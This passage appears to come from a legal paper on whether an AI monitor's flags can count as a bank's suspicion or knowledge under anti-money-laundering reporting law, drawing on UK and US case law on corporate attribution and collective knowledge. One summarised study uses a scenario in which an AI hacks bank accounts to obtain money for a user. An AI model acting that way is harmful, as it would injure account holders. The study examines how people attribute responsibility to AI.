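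The experiment also showed why it is hard to say which belief would count. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model had happened to follow. A bank that ran its monitor twice on the same payment might therefore get a suspicion from one run and none from the other. Two human analysts can also disagree, but each can tell a court what they thought. *K Ltd*'s test, under which the employee either suspects or does not, is hard to apply to a system whose answer can change between runs.

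Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Experiments on behaviour are unlikely to persuade someone who thinks belief requires a mind. A court would have to ask why the statute refers to suspicion.

In *Shah*, Hamblen identified two purposes for which Parliament used suspicion, which were to expose people to criminal liability and to trigger disclosures to the authorities. A guilty mind matters a great deal for criminal liability. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), which is about the public desire to punish AI, cites the philosopher Goetze's view that AI cannot be responsible for anything because it has "no sensitivity to moral reasoning". It hardly matters for disclosure whether the useful information came from a cashier or a computer.

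The UK Act uses the same word for both purposes, and a court would probably be reluctant to give a word in a criminal statute a wider meaning than its readers expect. The offences also apply to a "person", which includes a company but not software, so a prosecutor would have to show that the monitor's state was the company's own, perhaps using theories that treat a firm's systems as part of its extended mind. A flag alone is therefore probably not a suspicion under the purely subjective tests. That conclusion is fairly safe when the flag is only a score, but less so when an AI agent has investigated a customer and recommended a report.

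### How people ascribe knowledge to machines

Judges often give statutory words their ordinary meaning, so it matters whether ordinary people would say that a machine knows something. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 Americans a story in which Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or an AI robot. Participants rated how far they agreed that Jarvis "knew" the pollution would happen.

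Participants credited the robot, the human and the company with much the same knowledge. The researchers suspected that people might be speaking loosely about the robot, so they also offered more cautious wording, such as "had information" or the word "knew" in quotation marks. Participants were no more inclined to use this wording for the robot than for the human or the company.

The one exception was that participants credited the robot with less knowledge than the human when the story said that the robot knew about the danger and that people had fallen ill. They also blamed the robot less. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, which is that people look for a human who is truly responsible after real harm. Trials about unreported crimes usually follow real harm, so the exception may matter more in court than the general result.

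The study is weaker evidence that a machine can have a suspicion than it appears. In the versions where Jarvis had knowledge, participants read that "Jarvis knows this". They accepted the word "knows" when somebody else applied it to a robot, but nobody asked them whether a score of 0.83 in an unread queue amounts to knowledge.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) came a little closer by varying how much the AI decided for itself. In its story, a user wants money and an AI hacks bank accounts to get it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI could each foresee the financial losses.

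| Who chose the hacking | AI's foresight | User's foresight |
|---|---|---|
| The user ordered it | 52 | 81 |
| The AI chose it as a way to make money | 69 | 42 |

Foresight is not the same as knowledge, and each group had only about 55 people. Still, the pattern suggests that jurors might attribute more awareness to an AI agent that plans its own investigation than to a filter that applies the bank's rules. Marketing could also affect jurors' views, as *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) suggests. A bank that calls its monitor a "digital investigator" may find it awkward to tell a jury that the system only performed calculations.

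### Reports that nobody checked

In June 2015 Google reported a user named Luke Wilson to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, without any employee having opened his files. Not long before, Longmore had believed that a report without human input was almost impossible to suppose. Google's report led to *United States v. Wilson* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how the company's system worked.

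Google's employees, trained by its lawyers, looked at images and decided which were apparent child sexual abuse material. Software then computed a hash for each one, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of the file. Google kept the hashes and compared them with those of newly uploaded files. When four of Wilson's email attachments matched, the system generated a report and sent it to NCMEC without anyone at Google opening the attachments. NCMEC forwarded the files to a police task force, also without opening them. An officer named Thompson then looked at them without a warrant.

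Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, as the court quoted it, requires a provider to report only once it has "actual knowledge" of facts or circumstances from which there is an apparent violation, and then as soon as reasonably possible. Providers do not have to search for violations. Judge Berzon nevertheless wrote that Google had made its report "as required by federal law". Taken literally, that means Google obtained actual knowledge from a match nobody had looked at.

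The phrase deserves little weight. Google had already reported Wilson, so nobody needed to argue about whether it was required to. The appeal was about whether Thompson needed a warrant, and the court held that he did.

If anything, the court's reasoning on the warrant supports the opposite view. The government argued that Thompson had only confirmed what Google's employees "already knew and could say". The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because Google had kept the hashes but not the original images, and the record did not identify the employee who had viewed those images. The court said the attachments were "at most 'suspected'" child pornography until Thompson opened them. It therefore called the files suspected even though no particular person had been shown to suspect anything about them, but it was describing the evidence, not interpreting a reporting law.

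An employee had once looked at a picture and judged it illegal, and that judgement also applied to Wilson's file if the two were identical. But the employee had not thought about Wilson, and it was the software that linked the judgement to him.

How far that matters depends on the quality of the match. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Says Warrantless Search of Google Files Automatically Reported to Police* (2021) quotes the trial court's finding of a "virtual certainty" that Wilson's files were the same as ones an employee had already identified. The appeal judges thought the evidence about Google's technology was too thin to prove the files were exact duplicates. Even a good hash match shows only that a file is the same as one a person has already judged. The bank's monitor flags activity that no person has judged beforehand, and it is wrong 92% of the time. Image matching is therefore a poor precedent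 for treating an ordinary AI flag as knowledge.

Even for image matches, the use of human review varied. The U.S. District Court's order in Wilson's case quotes Google as saying that it reported some matches automatically and looked again at others. Apple's 2021 plans for a similar system included human review before any report, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google-Flagged Child Porn Case Shows Court Split on Privacy*. Courts also disagreed about the search of the four images in Wilson's case, which a California appeal court upheld.

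Banking has a closer example. In *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, replied to a bank that wanted to automate some suspicious activity reports. The reports concerned structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid the currency report required above $10,000. Software would look for a fixed set of patterns, fill in the form and write the narrative, and the bank would file the report without a manual investigation.

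As safeguards, the bank proposed that a person would investigate if an alert involved anything besides structuring, if the bank had reported the customer before, or if other high-risk activity, such as wire transfers to certain countries, occurred at about the same time. Another alert within 90 days would also lead to a manual review. Staff would check a sample of the reports after filing and correct any deficient ones.

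The OCC concluded that its rules allowed this if the bank kept strong controls. It reasoned that the phrase "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" requires some diligence, but that the amount can vary with the difficulty of the judgement. Several cash transactions close together, all below the threshold, may provide "an objective reason to suspect" structuring, but a person might need to look at a departure from a customer's normal activity first.

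A footnote adds that a bank may "rebut this suspicion" through a manual investigation. This wording implies that the suspicion exists before anyone has investigated, and it is the closest the OCC comes in the letter to saying that an alert can itself be a suspicion. The OCC did not need to go that far, because the US trigger includes "reason to suspect", and the pattern of deposits was enough to meet it regardless of the software's output or anyone's opinion. The OCC took no view on whether the scheme met FinCEN's separate rules or whether the automated reports would qualify for immunity from customers' lawsuits.

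Under the 2025 guidance from FinCEN and other agencies, a deposit near $10,000 does not by itself require a report. This is compatible with the OCC's letter, which dealt with when a bank may file automatically, not when it must file. But the guidance makes a single near-threshold deposit a weak basis for filing a report that no one has read. The agencies' officials also accepted that software could decide what people look at. Christina Cornell-Pape of the FDIC said banks need not "manually look through the information if it doesn't pop up", in remarks reported by ABA Banking Journal (2025).

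Newer AI products have kept a person near the end of the process. The agent FIS announced in 2026, for example, sends its highest-risk cases to a human investigator. But a report can have human input, the phrase Longmore used, without any person having suspected the customer. The employees who designed the automated structuring reports supplied plenty of input without thinking about any particular customer. An officer who approves fifty machine-written reports in ten minutes may not have thought about many of the customers either. Under *Da Silva*, an English court would have to ask what the officer actually thought about the customer who was suing.

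## Whose state of mind counts as the company's

A nominated officer who reads a flag and thinks the customer may well be laundering money has a suspicion, but the bank does not necessarily have one. English courts treat only a few of a large bank's employees as the bank itself, and which ones count depends on the purpose for which the court is deciding. American courts usually attribute to the company whatever an employee knows about matters within the job. Under both approaches, the company's knowledge or suspicion comes from a person, so a flag normally counts only through somebody who learns of it.

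### The company's directing mind

An English court can attribute a person's knowledge to a company in two ways, according to *Company Officers and Attribution of Knowledge* (1994). Under the identification doctrine, the court treats the people who manage and control the company as the company. Under the general law of agency, it treats an agent's knowledge as the knowledge of the principal, the person or company the agent acts for.

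In the leading case on identification, *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco shop had run out of washing powder at the advertised discount and charged a customer the full price. Tesco had a defence if it had taken reasonable care and the mistake was the act of another person. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager counted as another person, so Tesco was not guilty.

Lord Reid said that the board, the managing director and perhaps other senior officers act as the company. Their subordinates only carry out orders, even if they have some discretion. But if the board gives someone full discretion over part of its management, that person "can act as the company" within the limits of the delegation.

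An analyst who clears flags by following a procedure manual is in much the same position as the shop manager. The head of financial crime's state of mind is more likely to count as the company's, especially if the board has left that person to decide how to run the monitor and what to do about its output.

A company's directing mind can be someone who doesn't run the business from day to day. In *El Ajou v Dollar Land Holdings* (1994), a victim of a share fraud sued to recover money from a company that had received it for a London property project. The company's chairman knew where the money came from but took little part in running the business. The Court of Appeal counted his knowledge as the company's because he had arranged the investment. Lord Justice Hoffmann said that "different persons may for different purposes" be the company's directing mind and will.

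### How Meridian chooses a person

Hoffmann took this idea further in *Meridian*, the New Zealand case about an investment company that failed to give notice of a large shareholding. In *Agents Behaving Badly*, Worthington (2015) says that any modern discussion of attribution begins with Hoffmann's analysis.

The company's chief investment officer and senior portfolio manager had used funds under its management to buy the shares. They had authority to trade, but according to the Privy Council headnote, neither the board nor the managing director knew about the purchase. If only the board's and managing director's knowledge counted, the company had a plausible defence that it did not know there was anything to report.

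Hoffmann distinguished three kinds of attribution rule. A company's primary rules, usually in its constitution, make a board's decisions the company's decisions. General rules, such as those of agency, cover most of what employees do. When neither kind suits the statute, the court has to devise a special rule. Mackie explains in *Corporate Groups Common Officers and the Relevance of Capacity* that the court does this by asking whose act, knowledge or state of mind was meant to count under the statute as the company's for the purpose at hand.

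The New Zealand law was meant to let people in the market know quickly who was buying large stakes. Hoffmann reasoned that if only the board's knowledge counted, companies would benefit if their boards paid as little attention as possible to the investment managers. The Privy Council therefore treated the chief investment officer's knowledge as the company's and held that the company had broken its duty to give notice.

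That reasoning carries over fairly well to a bank whose directors never look at the monitor's output. A prosecutor could argue that the state of mind of the analyst who read the flag should count as the bank's, because otherwise the directors' ignorance would protect the bank. But Hoffmann also warned that a company does not know everything its employees know. A court has to find support in the particular statute for its choice of whose state of mind counts.

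Whose state of mind counts as the company's can also depend on who is suing whom. In *Bilta (UK) Ltd v Nazir* (2015), a company sued its own directors over a fraud, and they argued that their guilty knowledge was also the company's. The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument. Lord Neuberger wanted lawyers to drop the term "fraud exception" to attribution and agreed with Lord Mance that whether to attribute was an open question. A chief financial officer's knowledge might therefore count as the bank's when a customer sues the bank, but not when the bank sues the officer.

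### Which person was the bank in Shah v HSBC

When Jayesh Shah's claim reached trial, Mr Justice Supperstone had to decide which "natural person or persons" counted as HSBC's private bank in determining whether it had a suspicion. The relationship staff who looked after Shah's account had raised a concern and passed it through the compliance department to Michael Wigley, who decided whether to report it to the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), the authority that received such reports at the time.

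Shah's barrister argued that the suspicion that counted was that of the relationship and compliance staff. He relied on a test from *El Ajou*, under which the relevant person is whoever had "management and control" of the act in question. He said that act was the refusal to make the payment. Wigley had no control over Shah's accounts. The barrister also pointed to documents suggesting that compliance had already decided against the second payment before Wigley reported it. If he was right, Wigley's suspicion would not have been enough, and the bank would have had to prove what other people thought.

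The private bank could not produce any document appointing Wigley as its nominated officer, and he worked for a different company, HSBC Bank plc. His superior, Mr Brownlee, was the money laundering reporting officer for all of HSBC's UK regulated businesses and had delegated the role to him because the group was so large. Brownlee agreed in evidence that "technically" Wigley was not the nominated officer, since the private bank had not nominated him itself.

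The judge, Supperstone, treated Wigley as the nominated officer in practice, despite the missing appointment. Wigley was the only person who reported the private bank's suspicious transactions to the authorities, and both he and the bank's staff understood that to be his job. The law firm Macfarlanes summed up the result by saying that the reporting officer "constitutes the bank".

The judge also rejected the argument that somebody else had already made the decision. He thought the relationship staff had a suspicion and were asking people higher up what to do. Wigley then formed "his own independent suspicion" from the facts he knew, and he was free to decide whether to report. In an earlier appeal in the same case, the Court of Appeal had said the bank needed to call only its nominated officer as a witness, since he was the person who made the report.

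If an AI monitor replaced the relationship staff at the start of this process, Wigley's suspicion would still be the bank's, provided he considered the evidence in the flag and made up his own mind. A nominated officer who simply forwards whatever the monitor recommends is in a weaker position, because the bank's defence depended on independent judgement. The officer need not judge every payment afresh, however. Wigley said that his reports on Shah's third and fourth transfers resulted solely from the first two reports, and the judge still accepted that he had suspected each time.

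The ruling doesn't establish that only a nominated officer can suspect on a bank's behalf. HSBC wanted to prove that it had a suspicion, to excuse its delay, whereas a bank prosecuted for failing to report would deny having one. If only the nominated officer's suspicion counted in such a prosecution, a bank could protect itself by keeping the monitor's flags from that officer. Hoffmann had a similar worry about inattentive boards. A court could follow *El Ajou* and choose a different person when deciding whether the bank had a suspicion it failed to report.

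### Senior managers and failure to report

Parliament has since added a way to convict companies without finding a directing mind. Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since 26 December 2023, if a senior manager commits a listed economic crime while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company is also guilty of it.

The list included section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act, the failure-to-report offence that applies to people working in banks and other regulated firms. It left out sections 331 and 332, the equivalent offences for nominated officers, so the 2023 rule did not cover the offence most relevant to somebody in Wigley's job.

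Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 closed that gap on 29 June 2026. It repealed section 196 and extended the senior-manager rule to every offence, with an exception for some conduct outside the UK. A failure to report in 2025 would presumably still come under the old list. Mondaq notes that prosecutors can still use the identification doctrine instead, and that under the senior-manager rule they need not show that the organisation knew what the senior manager was doing. Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250* that having reasonable procedures is not a defence for the company.

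A senior manager must personally commit the offence before the bank can be liable through that manager, so a long queue of unread flags is not enough on its own. An unread flag doesn't make a manager suspicious, and even the reasonable-grounds test in section 330 requires that the information came to the manager.

A senior manager is an "individual" who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in running them. The word "individual" excludes software, however much of the bank's monitoring it does. It is also doubtful whether the rule would cover someone like Wigley, whose team was one manager and three clerical staff. The managers senior enough to count are often the least likely to have read a particular flag. Brownlee, who oversaw anti-laundering systems across HSBC's UK businesses, fits the definition better, but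 he had delegated the reports to Wigley because he could not handle them himself.

A chief financial officer is clearly a senior manager. If the officer in the invented case was laundering money through supplier payments, the bank could also be guilty of laundering, because approving such payments would usually fall within the officer's apparent authority. The officer's silence about their own crime is not the offence of failure to report, because section 330 concerns laundering by "another person".

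### An agent's knowledge in American law

American courts usually start from agency law's rule of imputation, under which they treat a principal as knowing what its agent knows. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, illustrates the rule with an art collector, Isabella, who hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the sale closes, Bernard learns that a woman called Maisie has an unrecorded claim on the land but doesn't tell Isabella. If a court imputes his knowledge to Isabella, she takes the land subject to Maisie's claim.

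DeMott accepts that imputation looks like a fiction, since one person's knowing something doesn't normally mean that another person knows it. She defends it partly because agents have a reason to keep quiet about facts their principals would prefer not to know. Without imputation, Isabella would benefit from an agent who said nothing. Hoffmann has a very similar concern about boards that avoid looking at what their managers do.

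DeMott was the Reporter, or lead drafter, for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law. According to a passage published by the American Law Institute, section 5.03 covers a fact that an agent "knows or has reason to know" if it is material to the agent's duties. The agent doesn't have to be senior. If the analyst who reviews flags opens the one about the chief financial officer and learns that the supplier is a sham, an American court could count that as the bank's knowledge without asking whether the analyst was its directing mind.

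The words "has reason to know" might even cover an analyst who has left the flag unopened in a queue. That reading would be weak if the analyst had no idea what the flag contained, but stronger if the subject line named the chief financial officer. Section 5.03 concerns a principal's relations with third parties, such as buyers and creditors, so whether it applies to a reporting duty depends on how the duty is worded. The HIPAA breach rule, for example, expressly attributes to a hospital what its workforce and agents know.

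Courts make an exception for agents who act against the company. They do not impute knowledge that an agent acquired in conduct "entirely adverse to the principal" (Loewenstein, 2013, *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*). If the chief financial officer was stealing from the bank through the sham supplier, the officer's knowledge might not count as the bank's. The exception would be harder to use if the officer was laundering a customer's money and the bank earned fees from it. In either case, an honest analyst's knowledge could still count as the bank's.

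The monitor's output is not an agent's knowledge, because under the Restatement an agent must be a person who can hold rights and owe duties. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* cites the Restatement's comment that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. The Restatement calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

Powell thinks this should change. The comment describes the position "at present", and he argues that its drafters were thinking of simple programs that follow instructions, rather than autonomous systems that respond to situations nobody anticipated. An AI agent that investigates suppliers by itself is closer to an autonomous system of this kind than a filter for large cash deposits is.

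But even if a court called the monitor an agent, it would still have to decide which facts to treat as the monitor's knowledge. Section 5.03 imputes knowledge of facts, and a flag with an 8% chance of being right is unlikely to count as knowledge that the customer is a criminal. The supplier's vacant address is more likely to count, because the monitor has found that fact. Recognising software as an agent would therefore do more to give a bank notice of the evidence in the flags than to establish that the bank knew the flags were right.

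### Recipient, operator and designer

As long as software is only a tool, a flag can become the company's knowledge or suspicion through the person who receives it, the person who operates the monitor or the person who designed the monitor. The recipient is the strongest candidate, because only the recipient is likely to have thought about the particular customer.

The operator runs the monitor, chooses its threshold and sees its statistics. But like the compliance manager who knows the monitor's precision, the operator has no particular customer in mind. The designer is even further removed from the customer, and may have finished work years before the payment. Yet a court has treated a designer's state of mind as the one that mattered.

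In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades made by two companies' programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software written by a Mr Boonen. The software offered to sell the currency ether at 10 bitcoin per unit if the list of other orders became empty or unusually thin. On 19 April 2017, after Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to several systems, the exchange automatically bought ether from B2C2 for some customers at about that price, far above the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued.

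Quoine argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price. Their mistake could undo the trades only if B2C2 knew about it, or should have known and had behaved unconscionably. But no one at B2C2 knew about the trades until after the software had made them. The court examined the programmer's knowledge because the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. It reasoned that the output of such programs follows from what the programmer decided.

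The trial judge had looked at the programmer's state of mind when the relevant code was written, in a passage quoted in *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?*, from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. The Court of Appeal extended the period until the contract was made and included the person running the program. Otherwise, somebody who discovered the mistake later could leave the program running and profit from the mistake.

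The lawyers Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected that nobody can sensibly attribute knowledge of a future mistake to a past programmer. The court replied that the programmer need not foresee the details of the mistake. It was enough that he foresaw that only somebody making that type of mistake would accept the offer, and designed the program to take advantage of it. Boonen had not done so, and B2C2 won on this issue.

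*Quoine* is hard to apply to an AI flag. A designer who writes a rule to catch repeated $3,000 deposits has foreseen a type of crime, but everyone who builds a monitor expects some customers to be criminals. If that expectation counted as suspicion, a bank would suspect every customer it flagged from the day it installed the software. It is also less clear what the designer of a machine-learning monitor decided. A trained monitor may always give the same payment the same score, but the designer did not choose the patterns behind it, and some language models can give different answers to the same input. The designer also often works for an outside supplier, whose employees' knowledge is not automatically the bank's.

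The court's point about the person running the program is more useful. Suppose the monitor's operator discovers that it never flags payments approved by executives, because investigators had always dismissed those alerts. If the operator leaves it running anyway, *Quoine* supports considering what the operator learned after the monitor was built. The operator may still not suspect any particular executive, but the bank could hardly claim that the absence of alerts was reassuring.

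An English judge approached a machine differently in *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007). According to SCL's *Lying to the Computer* (2007), Renault offered discounts through Fleetpro to members of the British Airline Pilots Association and their immediate families. Fleetpro's sole director passed the discounts on to internet brokers, who resold the cars to the public. Renault received orders for 217 cars over ten months and sued for just under £700,000.

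Deceit normally requires somebody to act on a false statement. But once the orders had been entered into Renault's computer, everything happened automatically, so it was not obvious that any person at Renault had been deceived. Judge Richard Seymour QC accepted that a fraudulent statement could in principle be made to "a machine acting on behalf of the claimant", provided the machine was set up to handle the transaction differently if it received the correct information. Renault still lost the case because it had profited on every car and so had suffered no loss. The judge's view of the machine is therefore not a binding precedent.

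In *Quoine*, the court looked for the knowledge of a person behind the software, while in *Fleetpro* the judge accepted that a company could be deceived even if no person was. A prosecutor might argue that if a company can be misled through its machine, it can also be informed through it. An AI monitor would easily meet the condition Seymour set in *Fleetpro*, since it holds or releases payments depending on the information it receives.

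Seymour's approach fits a duty that begins when a company "obtains information" much better than one that begins when it "suspects", because he asked how the machine processed information and did not have to decide whether it believed anything. He was also protecting the owner of a computer from somebody who lied to it. A court might be more hesitant to use the same reasoning to hold the owner criminally liable.

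### Whether Meridian lets a court name the monitor

Hoffmann did not give a closed list of people whose knowledge can count. In *Meridian* he wrote that there is "in fact no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. If those rules determine a company's state of mind, a court could in theory devise a special rule under which an AI system's flag counts as the company's knowledge or suspicion.

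The purpose of a reporting law may favour such a rule. Suppose one bank employs fifty analysts and another replaces them with an AI agent that investigates flags and closes most of them itself. The second bank may have better information about its customers but fewer people who suspect anything. If only human thoughts count, automation reduces what the bank knows in law even when it helps the bank find out more. That result is worse than the problem of inattentive boards in *Meridian*. Supperstone's approach also gives the rule some support, because he cared more about who did the nominated officer's job than about who had been appointed to it. According to LSJ, Australia's High Court has gone further and allowed a company's intention to come directly from its systems in an appropriate case.

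The main difficulty is that *Meridian* attributes a person's state of mind to a company. The investment officer knew about the shares, and the judges only had to decide whether his knowledge counted as the company's. If a monitor's output is not a suspicion, the monitor has no suspicion for a court to attribute to the company. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, says that the law currently treats AI as software or property, without legal personality or the capacity for a guilty mind. Hoffmann's language also assumes a person. He wrote that saying a company cannot do something means there is "no one whose doing of that act" would count as the company's.

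Mackie notes that courts turn to a special rule only when the primary and general rules provide no solution, and UK anti-laundering law already requires individual employees and nominated officers to report. When Parliament extended the senior-manager rule to all offences in 2026, it still defined a senior manager as an individual. If a special rule named the monitor, the invented bank would suspect every customer its monitor flagged, and might have to hold up their payments until it had consent to proceed.

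Courts may not need to make AI a legal person. Jones Walker, a US law firm, reports Gervais and Nay's argument that doing so is "a blunt instrument" and that existing rules on agency and attribution can solve the practical problems. Under *Meridian*, an English court could treat the state of mind of the analyst responsible for the queue, or of the manager who decided that nobody needed to read it, as the company's. That would remove most of the incentive to ignore flags without requiring the court to decide whether software can suspect.

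A court is therefore unlikely to treat the monitor's state as the company's state of mind under a law that requires actual suspicion, particularly in a criminal trial. It is more likely to do so under a law that requires only awareness or information.

A court would probably start with the analyst assigned to the flag on the chief financial officer's payments. If the analyst had opened the flag, one person would have had both the vacant address and the officer's bank account in front of them, and could explain what they thought. The case would be harder if one employee had seen only the address and another only the account, because each might have known too little to suspect anything.

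## Whether scattered knowledge can be added together, machine output included

Suppose one bank employee knows the supplier's address is a vacant plot, another knows the supplier's bank account is in the chief financial officer's name, and neither has told the other. Some American courts would treat the bank as knowing both facts, because they add together what its employees know. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine, and its best-known case concerns a bank that failed to file reports.

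### The withdrawals at the Prudential branch

James McDonough was a regular customer at the Bank of New England's Prudential branch, where he withdrew large sums of cash several times a month. Judge Bownes's appeal opinion in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) describes 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984 when he made out two to four cheques to cash, each for less than $10,000, and handed them all to one teller, who gave him a single sum of more than $10,000. The bank had 15 days to file a currency transaction report on each withdrawal. It filed none until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

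The bank argued that the rules gave no fair warning that several small cheques could count as one reportable transaction. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because the rules defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash, and the teller made one transfer however many cheques McDonough presented.

The bank's state of mind was a harder question, because failing to report was a crime only if it was wilful. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any one employee knew within the scope of the job. She added that the bank's knowledge was also "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If Employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. Her example combined what different employees knew about the law. The facts about McDonough did not need to be combined, because the teller who paid him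 saw everything that made the withdrawal reportable.

The judge treated wilfulness separately, and the employees' combined knowledge was not enough to prove it. The jury had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. She told jurors to assess indifference by considering how the bank had taught its staff the law, checked their compliance and responded to what it learned.

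Prosecutors had evidence of both. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Other staff guessed that he was a bookie. A May 1983 memo had instructed every branch manager and head teller to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. On 7 August 1984, law enforcement officers told the bank that McDonough's transactions were reportable. The bank still had time to report the withdrawal of 31 July but did not.

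The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts and acquitted McDonough, Murphy and a second head teller. Because the withdrawals formed a pattern worth more than $100,000 in a year, each count was a felony with a maximum fine of $500,000. The maximum for all 31 counts was $15.5 million. Bownes doesn't give the actual fine but describes it as far below the maximum. The First Circuit upheld the convictions.

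Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, lawyers at Covington & Burling, read the appeal as resting on Murphy's own knowledge and intent, which a court could attribute to the bank without combining it with what other employees knew (*How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, 2026). They therefore reject the inference from the split verdict that the jury convicted the bank by adding together the knowledge of innocent employees. Their reading leaves out part of the opinion, because Bownes also thought the jury could treat the staff's failure to ask questions as flagrant indifference. But on either reading, individual employees knew about the withdrawals and knew the rule, so the case is weak authority for convicting a company when no employee knew enough.

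### Why courts add knowledge together, and why some refuse

Large companies divide work among many employees, so knowledge is divided too. Bownes thought this made the instruction "not only proper but necessary". He quoted *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C.*, an earlier trucking case, which held that a company cannot plead innocence by arguing that no single employee had all the information and "comprehended its full import". Otherwise a company could stay ignorant by giving each employee only a small piece of the information.

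The bank objected that this would allow a jury to convict it merely for having poor internal communications. Nyquist and colleagues show the difficulty with an example. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest. Employee B knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. Added together, their knowledge makes the certificate look like a lie, even though neither employee lied. A prosecutor could then convict the company without proving that anyone had a guilty mind, although that proof would be needed to convict an individual.

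Courts often deal with this objection by adding up knowledge but not intent. A federal judge in Pennsylvania made this distinction in a 1990 case against LBS Bank. Massachusetts appeal judges accept collective knowledge for crimes that require only knowledge, but not for those that require intent or recklessness. In 2022 they relied on collective knowledge to find probable cause that a company had knowingly broken a labour trafficking law.

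None of these decisions concerned suspicion, and how the doctrine applies to it is less clear. A suspicion is a thought about the facts and in that respect resembles intent. If two employees each suspect nothing, combining what they know does not produce a suspicion, although it may produce a set of facts that would make a sensible person suspicious. The doctrine therefore suits the words "has reason to suspect" much better than "suspects".

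### Science Applications and the collective pool

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive material and promised that it had no conflicts of interest. It also worked for two companies on a project to clean up and recycle material from a government nuclear site. The government sued SAIC under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false payment claim to the government.

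The trial judge told jurors to treat the knowledge of SAIC's employees as if it were "combined into one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, they could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found 60 false claims and 17 false statements, and the court entered judgment for about $6.5 million.

Writing for the appeals court in Washington, D.C., Tatel ordered a new trial on those claims in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The Act defines "knowingly" as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, and he thought that pooling individuals' knowledge let the jury punish something closer to negligence. Jurors could have found against SAIC even if no individual knew about both the commission's contract and the other work, and even if the company had taken reasonable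 steps to look for conflicts.

The government relied on *Bank of New England*, but Tatel distinguished it, saying that proof of intent in that case had depended on particular employees. He also thought Congress had already dealt with companies that divide up their knowledge. A contractor's structure could be evidence of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if it prevented the contractor from learning the truth. A court that follows *Science Applications* will therefore focus more on why nobody combined what the company's employees knew than on the total of what they knew.

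It is uncertain how far the decision applies to a failure to report, because Tatel was interpreting a single statute, on false claims. Nyquist and colleagues point out that the older trucking cases involved a specific regulatory duty, courts that read "wilfully" to include plain indifference, and facts suggesting deliberate disregard. A bank's duty to file reports is a specific regulatory duty, so a court is more likely to accept the doctrine in a reporting case than in a typical fraud case. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that the bank was indifferent, and an honest failure to connect two facts would not prove it.

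### The link required in securities cases

Investors who sue a company for securities fraud must show that it had scienter, the guilty state of mind that fraud requires, when it made a misleading statement. They often try to rely on the knowledge of employees who were aware of the truth but had nothing to do with the statement.

In *Jackson v. Abernathy*, an investor alleged that two companies had misled shareholders about the quality of their surgical gowns. Three employees had testified in another case that the gowns' problems were well known within the companies. The law firm Proskauer reports that the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim because the investor had shown "no connective tissue" between those employees and the statements. The person whose state of mind counts must have made the statement or had some part in issuing it.

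Other courts have left more room for a collective approach. In *Rahman v. Kid Brands* (2013), the Third Circuit declined to decide whether investors can raise an inference of scienter against a company without raising one against an individual.

Suppose the bank tells investors that it knows of no misconduct by its executives while the flag on the chief financial officer is still in the queue. Under *Jackson*, investors would have to connect the flag's contents to someone who wrote or approved the statement. Showing that an analyst had read the flag would not be enough.

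When a company fails to report, no one has made a statement, so the nearest equivalent to the speaker is whoever decides whether to file. If a court applied the securities rule here, it would ask whether the information had reached that person, and a bank could again benefit from keeping flags away from the people who file its reports.

### Where prosecutors stand in 2026

Federal prosecutors have been moving away from collective knowledge. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that new guidelines on foreign bribery focused on individuals' misconduct "rather than collective knowledge theories" (*Head of Justice Department's Criminal Division Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). That December Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, took much the same position on corporate crime in general. According to Holland & Knight (2025), he said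 that prosecutors should seek a criminal resolution against a company only when they can identify at least one culpable individual. Galeotti accepted that there might be exceptions.

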